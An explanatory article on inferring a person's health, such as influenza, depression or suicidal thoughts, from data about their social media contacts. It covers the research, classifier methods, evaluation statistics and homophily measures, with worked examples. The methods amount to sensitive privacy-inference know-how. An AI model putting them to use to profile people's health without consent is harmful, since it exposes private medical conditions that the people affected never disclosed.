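# Inferring a person's health from their social network

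## What does it mean to infer someone's health from their contacts?

Inferring a person's health from their social network means using data about the people around them to estimate whether they have an illness. Most of the research uses social media, where posts and the links between accounts are often public. The conditions studied include influenza, depression, anxiety and suicidal thoughts. The estimate comes from a classifier, a program that sorts people into groups, such as ill and well, after training on examples that someone has already labeled.

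If a student catches influenza in February and stops posting on Twitter (now X) for a week, a program that searches the student's posts for words such as "fever" will find nothing from that week. But the student's followers are still posting, and some of them attend the same lectures or share the same kitchen. If several of them mention coughs and missed classes, a program can raise its estimate that the student is ill too. Bodnar, Barclay and colleagues (2014) had roughly this situation in mind in *On the Ground Validation of Online Diagnosis with Twitter and Medical Records*, when they tested whether contacts' tweets could reveal influenza in a sample made up mostly of students.

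The student is the target, the person whose health the program estimates (network researchers often write "ego"). A contact, also called a "neighbour" or "alter" in the technical literature, is anyone linked to the target by friendship, following or interaction. On Twitter, where links run in one direction, a friend is an account that the target follows, and a follower is an account that follows the target. A "friend" can therefore be a newspaper or a pop star with no personal connection to the target. A neighbour-based classifier is a program that predicts something about a target from data about the target's contacts, with or without the target's own data.

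### Four kinds of evidence

The most obvious evidence is what contacts write on their own pages. The classmates who complain about their coughs are not writing about the target, and may not know that the target is ill. *Detecting Early and Implicit Suicidal Ideation via Longitudinal and Information Environment Signals* (Shimgekar, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) used such posts from the discussion site Reddit. Its program took as input each target's posts and posts that prominent accounts in the target's network had written at about the same time.

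Contacts also write to the target, and a comment such as "Get well soon" under a photograph suggests that the target is ill. Jurgens, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky (2017), in *Writer Profiling Without the Writer's Text*, used the tweets that other people addressed to Twitter users to predict the users' gender, age, religion, diet and extroversion, but not illness. For every trait except age, these tweets worked at least as well as the users' own. Borquez and colleagues (2024), in *Recipient Profiling*, later showed that a classifier trained on messages from one dataset can still predict recipients' characteristics in another, with some loss of accuracy. The closest counterpart for health is *Exploring the Utility of Community-Generated Social Media Content for Detecting Depression* (Ricard, Marsch and colleagues, 2018), which looked for signs of depression in the comments under people's Instagram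 posts.

A program can also ignore the text and record only who the contacts are. *Predicting Mental Health from Followed Accounts on Twitter* uses a grid with a row for each of 661 users and a column for each account that enough of them followed. A cell holds a 1 if the user follows the account and a 0 otherwise. The researchers used this grid to predict scores for depression, anxiety, anger and post-traumatic stress. *Mental health prediction from social media connections* (2024) extends the idea to the user's followers and the accounts the user mentions. Using only contacts suits people who read a lot but post little, because they usually still follow accounts.

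The remaining evidence is the shape of the network: how many contacts the target has, how often they answer one another, and how many of the contacts know each other. In *Predicting Depression via Social Media*, De Choudhury, Gamon and colleagues (2013) found that depressed Twitter users had fewer followers on average than a comparison group (27 against 45). The depressed users also shared a larger fraction of their contacts with the people they talked to. But follower counts varied far more within each group than between the averages, with standard deviations of 78 and 91. Nobody could diagnose an individual from a follower count, so a classifier has to combine many weak signals like this one.

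### Adding to the target's data, or replacing it

Researchers either add contacts' data to the target's own posts to try to improve a prediction, or predict from the contacts' data alone. *Homophily and Latent Attribute Inference* (Al Zamal, Liu and Ruths, 2021, first presented in 2012) tested both approaches on Twitter users' gender, age and political affiliation. Adding friends' data improved the predictions for age and politics, and the friends' data alone did better than the users' own. Ricard and colleagues made the same comparison for depression, with one model using the captions people wrote, one using the comments they received and one using both.

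Replacement matters more for privacy because the target's usual defences don't work against it. Someone worried about a program that reads their posts can delete the posts, lock the account, or keep quiet about being ill, but none of this affects what other people have published. As Jurgens and colleagues write, "a person does not control what their friends say to them". Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell (2019), in *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity*, argue that a platform could in principle use the contacts who stayed to profile someone who has deleted their account. They measured how well a person's next words could be predicted, not how well an illness could be, but the argument applies to any trait that leaves a trace in a person's contacts.

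In practice, data from a target's contacts often still depends on what the target does. Instagram comments are attached to posts, so a target who posts nothing receives none, and the comments-only model of Ricard and colleagues also included the target's gender and number of posts. A list of followed accounts contains nothing the target wrote, but the target chose every account on it. The network measures of De Choudhury and colleagues came from exchanges of replies in which the target had to take part, except for the counts of followers and followed accounts. The example of the sick student depends least on the target, because the program reads only what followers wrote on their own pages. It still needs a list of the followers, which is public by default on Twitter.

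### Why contacts carry information at all

A contact's posts are useful for inferring the target's health because of homophily, the tendency of linked people to be more alike than randomly paired people. If people chose their contacts at random and never affected them afterwards, a contact's posts would usually be no better a guide than a stranger's. *Social Media for Mental Health* (2025), a survey of the field, reports that depressed people tend to cluster together. Many writers use "homophily" more narrowly to mean the habit of seeking out similar people, which is only one possible cause of the resemblance.

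Another way is contagion, in which one person's state changes a contact's, by infection or social influence. The student may have caught influenza from a flatmate. A shared environment can also make linked people alike without either affecting the other, as when everyone in a damp hall of residence develops a cough from the mould. These explanations are hard to tell apart from the outside. Khanam, Srivastava and Mago (2020) make this point in *The Homophily Principle in Social Network Analysis* about choice and influence, which tend to produce the same outcome. A classifier can often predict health without knowing which explanation is right. The researchers who worked with followed accounts could not tell whether depressed people chose particular accounts or the accounts affected their mood, but either would have helped the prediction.

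### How researchers score a classifier

Published results use a few common statistics, which are easiest to explain with an invented example. Suppose 100 people use a platform and 10 of them have depression. The base rate, the share of people in a population who have the condition, is then 10%. A neighbour-based classifier uses everyone's contacts to flag 15 people.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
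|---|---|---|---|
| Have depression | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Do not have depression | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of people whom the classifier sorts correctly, which here is 6 sick people and 81 well people out of 100, or 87%. A program that flagged nobody would score 90%, because 90 of the 100 people are well. When a condition is rare, accuracy depends mostly on how many well people the classifier leaves unflagged.

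Precision is the share of flagged people who have the condition, here 6 of 15, or 40%. Recall is the share of people with the condition whom the classifier flags, 6 of 10, or 60%. The two pull against each other, since flagging more freely catches more of the ten and also raises more false alarms. F1 combines them in their harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays low if either number is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 / (0.4 + 0.6) = 0.48

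The program that flags nobody has a recall of zero, which exposes it at once.

Most classifiers give each person a score, and a researcher picks the cut-off above which people are flagged. AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures the scores without a cut-off. Pairing each of the 10 people who have depression with each of the 90 who do not makes 900 pairs. If the person with depression has the higher score in 675 of them, the AUC is 675/900, or 0.75. Random scoring would give 0.5 and perfect scoring 1. An AUC of 0.75 looks decent, but it is compatible with the table above, where most of the flags are wrong.

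Precision depends heavily on the base rate. If the researchers had gathered 50 people with depression and 50 without, and the same classifier still caught 60% of the first group and wrongly flagged 10% of the second, it would have produced 30 correct flags and 5 false ones, raising its precision from 40% to 86%. Base rates differ between real studies. In the Instagram sample of Ricard and colleagues, 69 of 749 people, about 9%, scored in the range that the researchers counted as depression, whereas Shimgekar and colleagues built their sample from 500 users who had posted in a forum about suicidal thoughts and 500 who had never taken part in a mental health forum.

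These numbers are meaningful only if the classifier is tested on people who were not in its training data. With 100 people, a researcher can split the group into ten sets of ten, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until every set has been the test set. This is ten-fold cross-validation, the usual form of the method. A stricter approach is to hold some people out until the end. The study of followed accounts held out 223 of its 661 users and tested the final models on them.

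Such tests overstate a classifier's accuracy when information about the test cases reaches it during training, a problem called leakage. For instance, if a person's posts are split between the training and test sets, the program may recognise the person's style and score well without having learned anything about illness. To avoid this, Shimgekar and colleagues kept each user's data entirely in one set. A similar problem arises when researchers identify ill people by searching for statements of diagnosis and then leave those statements in the text, because the program can just look for them. The dataset used in *Mental health prediction from social media connections* omits them for that reason.

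### Where the approach came from

Studies of people's own posts came first. In the best-known early one for depression, published in 2013, De Choudhury and colleagues, then at Microsoft Research, tested whether a year of someone's tweets could predict a depressive episode. In the autumn of 2012 they recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and gave them a standard 20-question depression scale. Of the 1,583 who finished it, 637 shared their Twitter feeds with the researchers, and 476 remained after the researchers screened out careless answers and unsuitable dates. The researchers then used a cut-off on the scale to divide them into 171 people with depression and 305 without. According to the paper, all 476 had reported a diagnosis with a recent onset, so the comparison group was probably not in ordinary good health.

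The researchers reduced more than two million tweets to 188 numbers per person, covering how much people posted and how late at night, their emotional vocabulary, their mentions of antidepressants, basic demographic facts and the shape of their contact networks. In ten-fold cross-validation, the best classifier was about 70% accurate, with a precision of 0.74 and a recall of 0.63. Labelling everyone as not depressed would have been 64% accurate. The 70% is best taken as approximate, because with 171 depressed people among 476, that precision and recall imply an accuracy nearer 79%. The network measures alone were about 61% accurate, worse than labelling everyone as not depressed, although their precision of 0.63 against a base rate of 0.36 suggests that they held some information.

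Those network measures counted links and replies but did not include what the contacts had written. De Choudhury and colleagues noticed that their depressed users sat in small, close-knit groups. They wondered whether the contacts were people with similar experiences, but had too little data to check. *Machine Learning for Multimodal Mental Health Detection* (Khoo, Lim and colleagues, 2024) reviews 184 studies from 2015 to 2023, 55 of which used social media, and describes several whose predictions improved when researchers added content from other users. Shimgekar and colleagues fed the text of targets' and neighbours' posts directly into a language model, whereas the 2013 classifier used word counts and averages.

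## How does a neighbour-based classifier work?

The simplest neighbour-based classifiers check which of a person's contacts are ill and take a kind of average, without any learning. The most elaborate are neural networks that combine data from thousands of people. Researchers developed most of these methods for other uses, such as sorting web pages or finding fraudulent telephone accounts, and a lot of the evidence on how they behave still comes from those uses.

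### Letting the contacts vote

Suppose the student with influenza has three contacts, and a researcher already has an estimate of each one's chance of having influenza: 0.9 for a flatmate, 0.2 for a classmate and 0.1 for a cousin. This week the student exchanged five messages with the flatmate, one with the classmate and two with the cousin. A weighted vote multiplies each contact's probability by the strength of the tie, here the number of messages, and divides the sum by the total strength:

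(5 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.1) / (5 + 1 + 2) = 4.9 / 8 = 0.61

An unweighted average would be 0.40. The difference comes almost entirely from the flatmate, so the result depends heavily on whether messages are a good measure of tie strength, which the method doesn't check.

In *A Simple Relational Classifier* (2003), Macskassy and Provost recommended this kind of vote as a baseline for judging more complicated methods. The vote uses only the ties and the contacts' statuses, which might come from medical tests, questionnaires or another classifier that reads each contact's own posts. Any mistakes that classifier makes carry over into the vote.

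The vote works only if there is homophily, but ill people's contacts don't have to be mostly ill. Suppose 10% of a population has depression, and 20% of depressed people's contacts are depressed, against 9% of everyone else's. A typical depressed person then gets a vote of about 0.2, more than twice the usual 0.09, so the researcher has to set the cut-off well below one half.

*Classification in Networked Data* (Macskassy and Provost, 2007), a larger comparison, tested the vote on 12 datasets of films, research papers, web pages and companies. In a set of University of Texas web pages, about half of which belonged to students, the vote distinguished student pages from the rest with 91.2% accuracy without using their text. However, 90% of the pages were already labelled, and health researchers rarely have labels for such a large share of a network.

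### Repeating the vote across the network

Usually the researcher knows the health of only a few people, and most targets have no contacts among them. Label propagation deals with this by repeating the vote, using a number to represent each person's health status. People whose status is known keep their number throughout, and everyone else starts with a guess. In each round, the method replaces each guess with the average of that person's contacts' numbers from the round before. It stops when the numbers barely change.

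In a network of five people, Ana has tested positive for influenza and Eli has tested negative. Ben is in contact with Ana, Cal and Dee. Cal is in contact with Ben and Eli, and Dee only with Ben. All ties count equally.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (positive) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Cal | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Dee | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
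| Eli (negative) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In round 1, Ben's number is (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.67, while Dee's stays at 0.5 because Ben's starting value was 0.5. In round 2, Ben's number falls to (1 + 0.25 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.58 because Cal's has dropped, and Dee's rises to 0.67, Ben's number from round 1. Information about Ana therefore affects Dee's number, even though Dee has never met her.

The settled numbers can also be read as probabilities in a random walk, as Macskassy and Provost describe for telephone fraud. A walk that starts at Dee and repeatedly moves to a random contact of the current person has a two-in-three chance of reaching Ana before Eli. One weakness of this method is that Dee gets the same score as Ben, who is in contact with someone who has influenza. Dee is one step further away, and a real infection could easily stop at Ben.

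In *Predicting Social Status via Social Networks*, Fu, Xie and colleagues (2016) ran label propagation on 3.4 million users of Sina Weibo, a Chinese site similar to Twitter, to fill in missing universities, occupations and regions. Unknown users started at one half, as in the table. The researchers also fitted a weight for each tie, which set how much the tie counted. They hid some users' known details, ran the propagation, and adjusted the weights to bring the estimates closer to the hidden details. The weights depended on features such as the number of friends two users shared. The weights could not be negative, so a contact could only pull a target towards the contact's own group.

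Such a rigid assumption is useful when few labels are known. Macskassy and Provost compared the vote with a classifier that counts the labels around each item and learns how those counts relate to the item's own label. With 10% of labels known, the vote made on average 16% fewer errors than always guessing the most common class, whereas the learned classifier made 5% more. With 90% known, the learned classifier did slightly better, making 61% fewer errors than guessing, compared with 57% fewer for the vote.

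### Pooling what contacts write

To use pooled text, a researcher gathers the posts of a target's contacts, counts each word, and divides each count by the total number of words, so that a target with talkative contacts does not automatically look sicker. The researcher then trains an ordinary classifier on targets whose health is known, and it learns which words in contacts' posts are associated with illness. This method does not require estimating any contact's health.

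The researcher also has to choose how to average across contacts. Suppose the flatmate wrote 200 words this week, 12 of them about feeling ill, and the classmate wrote 100, with 4 about feeling ill. The cousin wrote 700 words about football. If the researcher pools all the words, illness makes up 16 of 1,000, or 1.6%. If the researcher instead calculates each contact's share (6%, 4% and 0%) and averages the three, the result is 3.3%. Pooling gives the cousin the most weight because he or she wrote the most, while averaging the shares would count a contact who wrote ten words as much as one who wrote a thousand.

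A common choice of classifier is logistic regression, which turns the word shares into a probability p:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

Each x is the share of one word or group of words, each w is its weight, and b is a constant that sets the starting level. A positive weight raises the estimate, and a negative weight lowers it. The program learns the weights, so nobody has to decide beforehand what a word implies. If the contacts of ill people often write "thinking of you", that phrase can get a positive weight even when all the contacts are well.

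Researchers can also add other kinds of data. *Privacy in Social Media* (Beigi and Liu, 2018), a survey of privacy attacks, describes a classifier that combined friends' details with posts on people's walls to infer undisclosed attributes.

Pooling contacts' text discards who wrote what, so three contacts who each mention a cough once look the same as one contact who mentions it three times. Most of what people write also has nothing to do with their friends' health. Macskassy and Provost recount a 1998 experiment on web pages by Chakrabarti and colleagues, in which adding the text of neighbouring pages generally made classification worse, while adding only the neighbours' inferred categories made it better. Web pages differ from people, but in both cases irrelevant words can hide a small signal.

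### Using contacts' identities

A classifier can also use only the identity of each contact. For example, researchers predicted depression scores from a grid of followed accounts. Logistic regression can learn a weight for each account, which has its own column in such a grid. Beigi and Liu report that this method, known as LINK, did best among the link-only methods in an early study of how private attributes leak through social networks.

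LINK can work even where friends are no more alike than strangers. Altenburger and Ugander (2017), in *Bias and variance in the social structure of gender*, examined Facebook friendships from 2005 at 97 American colleges. At Amherst College, which had almost equal numbers of men and women in the data, 55% of women's friendships were with women and 51% of men's were with men. A vote of friends therefore had little information to use, but LINK predicted gender well. It could do so because some students had mostly female friends and others mostly male friends, whatever their own gender, a pattern Altenburger and Ugander call "monophily". Being friends with one of these students is a clue to a person's gender, and LINK can learn it from the genders of that student's other friends. In simulated networks with monophily and no homophily, the vote and label propagation had no predictive power, and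 LINK still performed well.

The same thing could happen with health. A counsellor who writes about depression may be well but have hundreds of depressed followers. A vote would count the counsellor as evidence that a follower is well, whereas a classifier with a column for the counsellor's account can learn that following it is evidence of depression.

The drawback is that the program learns nothing general about contacts. A counsellor whom nobody in the training data follows has no column. An account with a single follower has a column, but the program could easily treat that follower's depression as a pattern. Researchers therefore drop rarely followed accounts, or penalise large weights so that the classifier relies on a column only when data from many people support it.

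### Graph neural networks

"Graph" is the mathematical word for a network, and a graph neural network represents each person by combining their features with those of their contacts. Its usual building block is the graph convolution, which in a simple form is

Z = σ(D⁻¹AXW)

- X is a table with a row for each person and a column for each feature, such as the share of their words that are about feeling ill.
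- A is a table of links, with a 1 where two people are linked and a 0 where they are not. It also has a 1 linking each person to themselves, so that their own features count.
- D contains each person's number of links, including the link to themselves. Multiplying A by X adds up the features of a person and their contacts, and D⁻¹ divides the sum by the number of links to make an average.
- W is a table of weights that the network learns during training. It mixes the averaged features into new ones.
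- σ is a fixed function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Without it, several layers in a row would amount to one large weighted sum.
- Z is the result, a new row of numbers for each person.

Suppose the only feature is the share of a person's words that are about feeling ill. The student's share is 0.02, and the contacts' shares are, as before, 0.06, 0.04 and 0.00, so the average is (0.02 + 0.06 + 0.04 + 0.00) / 4 = 0.03. If the learned weight W is 50, the output is 50 × 0.03 = 1.5, which σ leaves unchanged because it is positive. A final layer turns numbers like this one into a probability of illness.

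*Beyond Fixed Depth* (Hevapathige, Wijesinghe and Zehmakan, 2025) uses this plain average to analyse how such networks behave. *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (Abbahaddou, 2025) describes the more common version, which first divides each contact's features by the square root of the product of the two people's numbers of links. A celebrity with a million followers then counts for much less than a flatmate with thirty.

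Attention lets the network learn during training how much each contact should count, whereas in the earlier vote the researcher set the weights by counting messages. The network computes a score for each pair of linked people from both people's features, then rescales each target's scores so that they add up to 1. If the student gets a weight of 0.1, the flatmate 0.6, the classmate 0.2 and the cousin 0.1, the weighted average is 0.046 instead of 0.03. The weights can differ from one target to the next.

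One layer brings in only direct contacts. After that layer, the flatmate's row contains an average over the flatmate's own contacts, so a second layer passes some of their information on to the student. Each further layer reaches one step further out. If everyone had 100 contacts and no two people shared any, two layers would cover about 10,000 people. Many programs keep the work manageable by sampling a fixed number of contacts at each step. Extra layers also lead to what Abbahaddou describes as oversmoothing. After enough rounds of averaging, everyone's numbers are too similar for the network to distinguish one person from another.

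### When contacts differ from the target

The weighted vote and label propagation assume that contacts tend to share the target's status. Where contacts tend to differ, both methods can do worse than ignoring the network. When Macskassy and Provost joined the Texas web pages by their actual hyperlinks, the vote made 23% more errors than giving every page the more common label. Students tend to link to their supervisors and research groups instead of to each other, so the hyperlinks joined pages with different labels. *Transductive Classification Methods for Mixed Graphs* (2012) adapts the vote to networks that contain ties between similar items and ties between dissimilar ones, but the original rule cannot identify which ties are which.

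Classifiers that use pooled text, identity features or graph neural networks can learn any relation that holds regularly in the training data, including one where people tend to differ from their contacts. If ill people's contacts were unusually cheerful online, the classifier would give cheerful words positive weights as signs of illness. But these methods need enough labelled targets to learn from.

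A plain graph convolution averages the target's features with the contacts' before applying any learned weights, which limits what it can distinguish. If an ill person and a well person have only each other as contacts, both get the same average, and no choice of weights W can separate them. A network that keeps the target's own features separate from the contacts' average avoids this problem.

With more contacts, the convolution copes better. Hevapathige and colleagues worked out how much averaging helps in a simplified model with two groups of people. Compared with using the target's own features alone, averaging multiplies the strength of the signal relative to the noise by

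(1 + s − o)² / (n + 1)

where s is the number of contacts with the target's status, o is the number with the opposite status, and n is the total. Ten contacts who all share the target's status give 121/11 = 11, a large gain. Ten who all have the opposite status give 81/11, or about 7.4, which is nearly as good, because the network can learn to reverse the signal. An even split gives 1/11, so the target would have been far better off without the contacts. The formula assumes that ill and well people have the same mix of like and unlike contacts, which is unrealistic for a rare illness, where nearly everyone's contacts are mostly well.

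### Choosing which contacts to include

More contacts can help. *Dynamic Stacked Generalization for Node Classification on Networks* (2016) reports that on a network of computer science papers, the vote became much more accurate as the number of a paper's neighbours rose from 1 to 10. Averaging over more neighbours reduces the influence of unusual ones.

Adding contacts stops helping when they are poorly chosen. If only half of the contacts share the target's status, going from ten contacts to a hundred worsens the factor in Hevapathige and colleagues' formula from 1/11 to 1/101. If six of ten contacts share the target's status, the factor is 9/11, still slightly worse than with no contacts, but a hundred contacts with the same 60% share would give about 4.4. A weak resemblance is therefore worth using only if there are many contacts to average over.

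On Twitter or Weibo, one obvious filter keeps only pairs who follow each other. Fu and colleagues found that two Weibo users who followed each other belonged to the same university group 13.5% of the time, compared with 7.5% when only one followed the other and 1.8% when neither did. They ran their propagation on mutual ties alone. But for occupation, mutual and one-way ties were almost equally informative, at 48% and 47%, so the filter discarded useful contacts. Other researchers weight ties by how often people interact, which Beigi and Liu describe as a way to keep unreliable information from spreading when a program infers where users live. Shimgekar and colleagues instead selected prominent accounts in their work on suicidal thoughts.

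Combining several kinds of tie doesn't reliably help either. When Macskassy and Provost predicted which films would have a successful opening weekend, linking films from the same production company removed 65% of the errors made by always guessing the more common outcome. Adding links for shared actors, directors and producers lowered that to 53%. But on student web pages from Wisconsin, adding hyperlinks to the existing ties raised the share of errors removed from 79% to 86%. In 8 of 10 cases, the researchers could have picked the best ties in advance by choosing those that scored highest on a measure of how alike the linked items were.

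## How alike must friends be for the inference to work?

To choose ties by how similar the linked people are, we need a way to measure similarity. The obvious measure is edge homophily, the share of ties that join two people with the same health status. For a rare illness, this share is high in almost any network because most ties join two people who don't have it.

### Measuring likeness when illness is rare

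Edge homophily is the share of ties that join two people of the same health status. Suppose 8% of a population is ill and everyone has the same number of contacts. If ties form at random, edge homophily is 0.08² + 0.92², or 85.3%. If ill people's contacts are instead ill 16% of the time, twice the average, it rises only to 86.6%.

| Ties that join | Random ties | Ill people's contacts ill twice as often |
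|---|---|---|
| Two ill people | 0.64% | 1.28% |
| An ill person and a well person | 14.72% | 13.44% |
| Two well people | 84.64% | 85.28% |
| Two people of the same status (total) | 85.28% | 86.56% |

Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024) give a more extreme case in *Revisiting Graph Homophily Measures*. If 98 people in 100 belong to one group and ties form at random, edge homophily, the share of ties that join members of the same group, is 0.96, even though nobody prefers their own group. A measure of homophily therefore needs an explicit model of how many such ties would form by chance, as Laber and Klein (2026) stress in *A Guide to Higher-Order Homophily*.

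Adjusted homophily, also called the assortativity coefficient, subtracts the chance level:

adjusted homophily = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.8656 − 0.8528) / (1 − 0.8528) = 0.087

Adjusted homophily is 0 when ties are random and 1 when people have ties only to others of the same status. In this example, it is the difference between the percentage of ill people's contacts who are ill and the percentage of well people's contacts who are ill. With 1,000 people who have ten contacts each, the 80 ill people have 800 contacts, of whom 128 (16%) are ill and 672 are well. Those 672 ties are the only ones between ill and well people, so 672 of the well people's 9,200 contacts are ill, or 7.3%. Adjusted homophily is therefore 16% minus 7.3%, or 8.7 percentage points.

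Saxena, Kumar and Meena (2025), in *Homophily in Complex Networks*, warn that unequal group sizes severely bias the measure. Its zero point is correct, but the rest of the scale shifts with the base rate. If no ill person had an ill contact, the most extreme avoidance possible, the example would score −0.087 instead of −1. Mironov and Prokhorenkova propose a replacement, "unbiased homophily", which normally runs from −1 to 1 and gives about 0.22 for the original example. Each measure's score is correct on its own scale, so both are easy to misread without the underlying percentages.

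Ratios can also mislead when the base rate is low. In *When Do LLMs Generate Realistic Social Networks?*, Kilaru, Manikyala and colleagues (2026) measured how alike friends were in networks that language models had generated for 50 fictional people. One method joined people with shared interests 2.1 times as often as chance, the highest ratio for any trait, but the researchers note that the chance level was only 4.6%. Similarly, if an illness is twice as common as usual among the friends of people who have it, it affects 16% of those friends when the base rate is 8%, but only 2% when the base rate is 1%.

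### From ill contacts to a probability

Bayes' rule turns these percentages into an estimate for one person:

P(ill, given the evidence) = P(the evidence, if ill) × P(ill) / P(the evidence)

If all we know is that one randomly chosen contact is ill, the target's probability of being ill doubles from 8% to 16% (0.16 × 0.08 / 0.08 = 0.16).

Several contacts are easier to combine using odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not. The target's odds of being ill start at 0.08/0.92, or 0.087. Each ill contact multiplies the odds by 0.16/0.073, about 2.19, because ill people have that many times as many ill contacts as well people do. Each well contact multiplies them by 0.84/0.927, about 0.91. A target with one ill contact and nine well ones therefore has odds of 0.087 × 2.19 × 0.91⁹, or about 0.08, a probability of 7%.

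| Ill contacts out of ten | Target's probability of being ill |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3% |
| 1 | 7% |
| 2 | 16% |
| 3 | 31% |
| 4 | 53% |

One ill contact alone doubled the estimate, but one ill contact and nine well ones lower it slightly, because the nine together outweigh the ill one.

Three ill contacts raise the estimate to 31%, but few people have that many. If each contact's status is independent of the others', about 21% of ill people and 3% of well people would have at least three ill contacts out of ten. If clustering were stronger, with ill people's contacts ill 32% of the time (four times the average), about 67% of ill people would have at least three, compared with 2% of well people.

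More contacts can make up for weak clustering. With the original 16%, counting ill contacts gives an AUC of about 0.72 when everyone has ten contacts, and would give about 0.97 with a hundred. In theory, then, friends don't have to be very alike if there are enough of them and the program has data on who is ill. But combining the evidence this way also relies on an assumption that doesn't hold for real friendships.

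### When contacts know each other

The assumption is that contacts' illnesses are independent of one another given the target's status. This means that if we already know whether the target is ill, learning that one contact is ill doesn't change how likely the others are to be ill.

Suppose three of the target's ten contacts share a flat and always fall ill together. All three are now ill, and the other seven contacts are well. A program that treats the flatmates as separate pieces of evidence puts the target's probability of being ill at 31%, but counting them as one piece of evidence gives about 9%. The same mistake can also make the estimate too low. Ten well contacts who always share a status should lower it from the base rate of 8% to 7.3%, but a program that counts all ten separately lowers it to 3%. In both cases the program is overconfident because it moves the estimate too far from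 the base rate.

Overconfidence matters less if the only aim is to rank people, because a program can rank them correctly even when its probabilities are wrong. But the ranking also suffers when some people's contacts know each other and other people's don't. Someone whose three ill contacts are flatmates would get the same score as someone whose three ill contacts are strangers to each other, although the strangers are much better evidence.

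The clustering coefficient is the share of pairs of a person's contacts who are linked to each other. Shuai, Shen and colleagues (2016), in *Mining Online Social Data for Detecting Social Network Mental Disorders*, cite an average of 0.059 for Facebook. Even at that rate, about 290 of the 4,950 pairs among a hundred friends would know each other. Contacts who have never met can also be statistically dependent, for instance if they work in the same building.

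### Friends of friends

In their gender study, Altenburger and Ugander tested directly whether each friend's gender is an independent draw. If it were, the share of women among people's friends would vary from person to person only as much as expected by chance. It varied more than that in all 97 college networks. The extra variation is a sign of monophily, in which a person's contacts resemble one another without necessarily resembling the person.

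Monophily makes friends of friends useful even when friends are not. Suppose again that 8% of people are ill, and that ill people's contacts are ill no more often than anyone else's. Half the population, ill and well alike, has contacts of whom 14% are ill, perhaps because they volunteer in support groups. For the other half the figure is 2%. Knowing that a friend is ill leaves the target's probability at 8%. But if another contact of that friend is ill, the friend probably belongs to the first half:

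P(first half) = 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.02) = 0.875

P(target ill) = 0.875 × 0.14 + 0.125 × 0.02 = 0.125

The estimate rises from 8% to 12.5% without using any information about the friend's own health. A target also has many more friends of friends than friends, so these small increases can add up.

Altenburger and Ugander predicted people's gender from a vote of their friends and from a vote of their friends of friends, counting someone twice if two friends led to them. The friends-of-friends vote did considerably better across the colleges. How well the friends' vote did depended on a college's homophily, while the friends-of-friends vote depended on its monophily. The researchers describe this as the difference between "the company you keep" and "the company you're kept in". Gender splits a college roughly in half, so the result shows that the mechanism is real but not how strong it is for a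 rare illness.

### What graph neural networks can do without homophily

Researchers long assumed that graph neural networks need homophily, the tendency of linked items to be alike, because the standard networks average over contacts. The survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) describes the question as unsettled, because standard networks do well on some data where linked items mostly differ.

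Rubin, Loomba and Jones (2025) offer a mathematical explanation in *Limits of message passing for node classification*. They prove that the limit on how strongly a message-passing network can respond to differences between groups depends on likeness between people several steps apart, not just between direct contacts. Two kinds of social network are best. In one, each cluster contains a single group. In the other, each cluster contains two groups and every tie crosses from one to the other, so direct contacts always differ but friends of friends always match. Performance is worst in between, where some ties are within groups and others cross between them. The researchers call this the "mid-homophily pitfall".

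The second structure cannot exist for a rare illness if ill and well people have similar numbers of contacts, because there are too few ill people for well people to have only ill contacts. When 8% of people are ill, only 8.7% of well people's contacts would be ill even if ill people had no ill contacts. The classifier would then have to tell 0% from 8.7%, the same gap as in the earlier example. This is the largest gap that avoidance can produce, though homophily can produce larger ones.

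*Neighbourhood Transformer* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a graph neural network that uses friends of friends directly, a design based on monophily. An ordinary graph neural network blends a contact's other contacts together before their information reaches the target. In this one, everyone who shares a contact exchanges information first, and attention weights let the target draw mostly on those who are similar. The motivating example is fraud, where a fraudster's direct contacts look innocent because most people who trade with a fraudster are honest. On ten datasets, half with high homophily and half with low, the design was more accurate than the existing methods tested.

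Ness, Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026) report a less encouraging result for health in *Disentangling Homophily and Rarity*. They trained six graph neural networks on five datasets and examined which items the networks got wrong. Items that differed from most of their neighbours tended to be harder, whether rare or common in the dataset. On the three low-homophily datasets, designs meant for low homophily were not clearly better than standard designs, or even than a plain neural network that ignored the links. On the two high-homophily datasets, the plain network did better than all six graph neural networks on the items that differed from their neighbours.

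None of the five datasets concerned illness, but the finding is relevant to it. In the 8% example, 93% of a well person's contacts are also well, but only 16% of an ill person's contacts are also ill. The network as a whole looks homophilic, yet the people the classifier is supposed to find have mostly well contacts. If the pattern carries over, a graph neural network could score well overall and still do worse on ill people than a program that reads only their own posts.

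Some of this loss is reversible. Ness and colleagues retrained parts of each network, giving more weight to the groups on which it had performed badly. In eight of the 17 combinations of network and dataset with clear results, retraining only the last layer achieved more than 70% of the improvement from retraining the whole network. Retraining all the layers after the averaging step did so in 13. The information about the difficult items had often survived the averaging, and the later layers had used it badly. However, the improvement often came with more mistakes on the other items, which in a health application would mostly be well people.

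### How much do health traits cluster online?

All these calculations depend on how often ill people's contacts are also ill, and good measurements of this from social media are scarce. The survey *Online Social Network Analysis* (2015) reports a finding by Bollen and colleagues that happy users tend to be linked to each other. A more detailed study concerns adverse childhood experiences, such as abuse, neglect or a parent's imprisonment. These experiences are associated with later depression, substance use and heart disease, though they are not illnesses themselves.

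In *Web-Based Social Networks of Individuals With Adverse Childhood Experiences*, Cao, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier on the titles of Reddit posts, half from a support forum for people with abusive parents and half from a forum with generally more positive content about childhood. It distinguished the two forums' titles with about 83% accuracy. The researchers then used it to score tweets, and scored each Twitter user based on the highest-scoring tenth of their tweets. They compared just over 120 high-scoring users with two groups of just over 100 whose tweets all scored low, and examined up to 100 followers and 100 followed accounts for each person.

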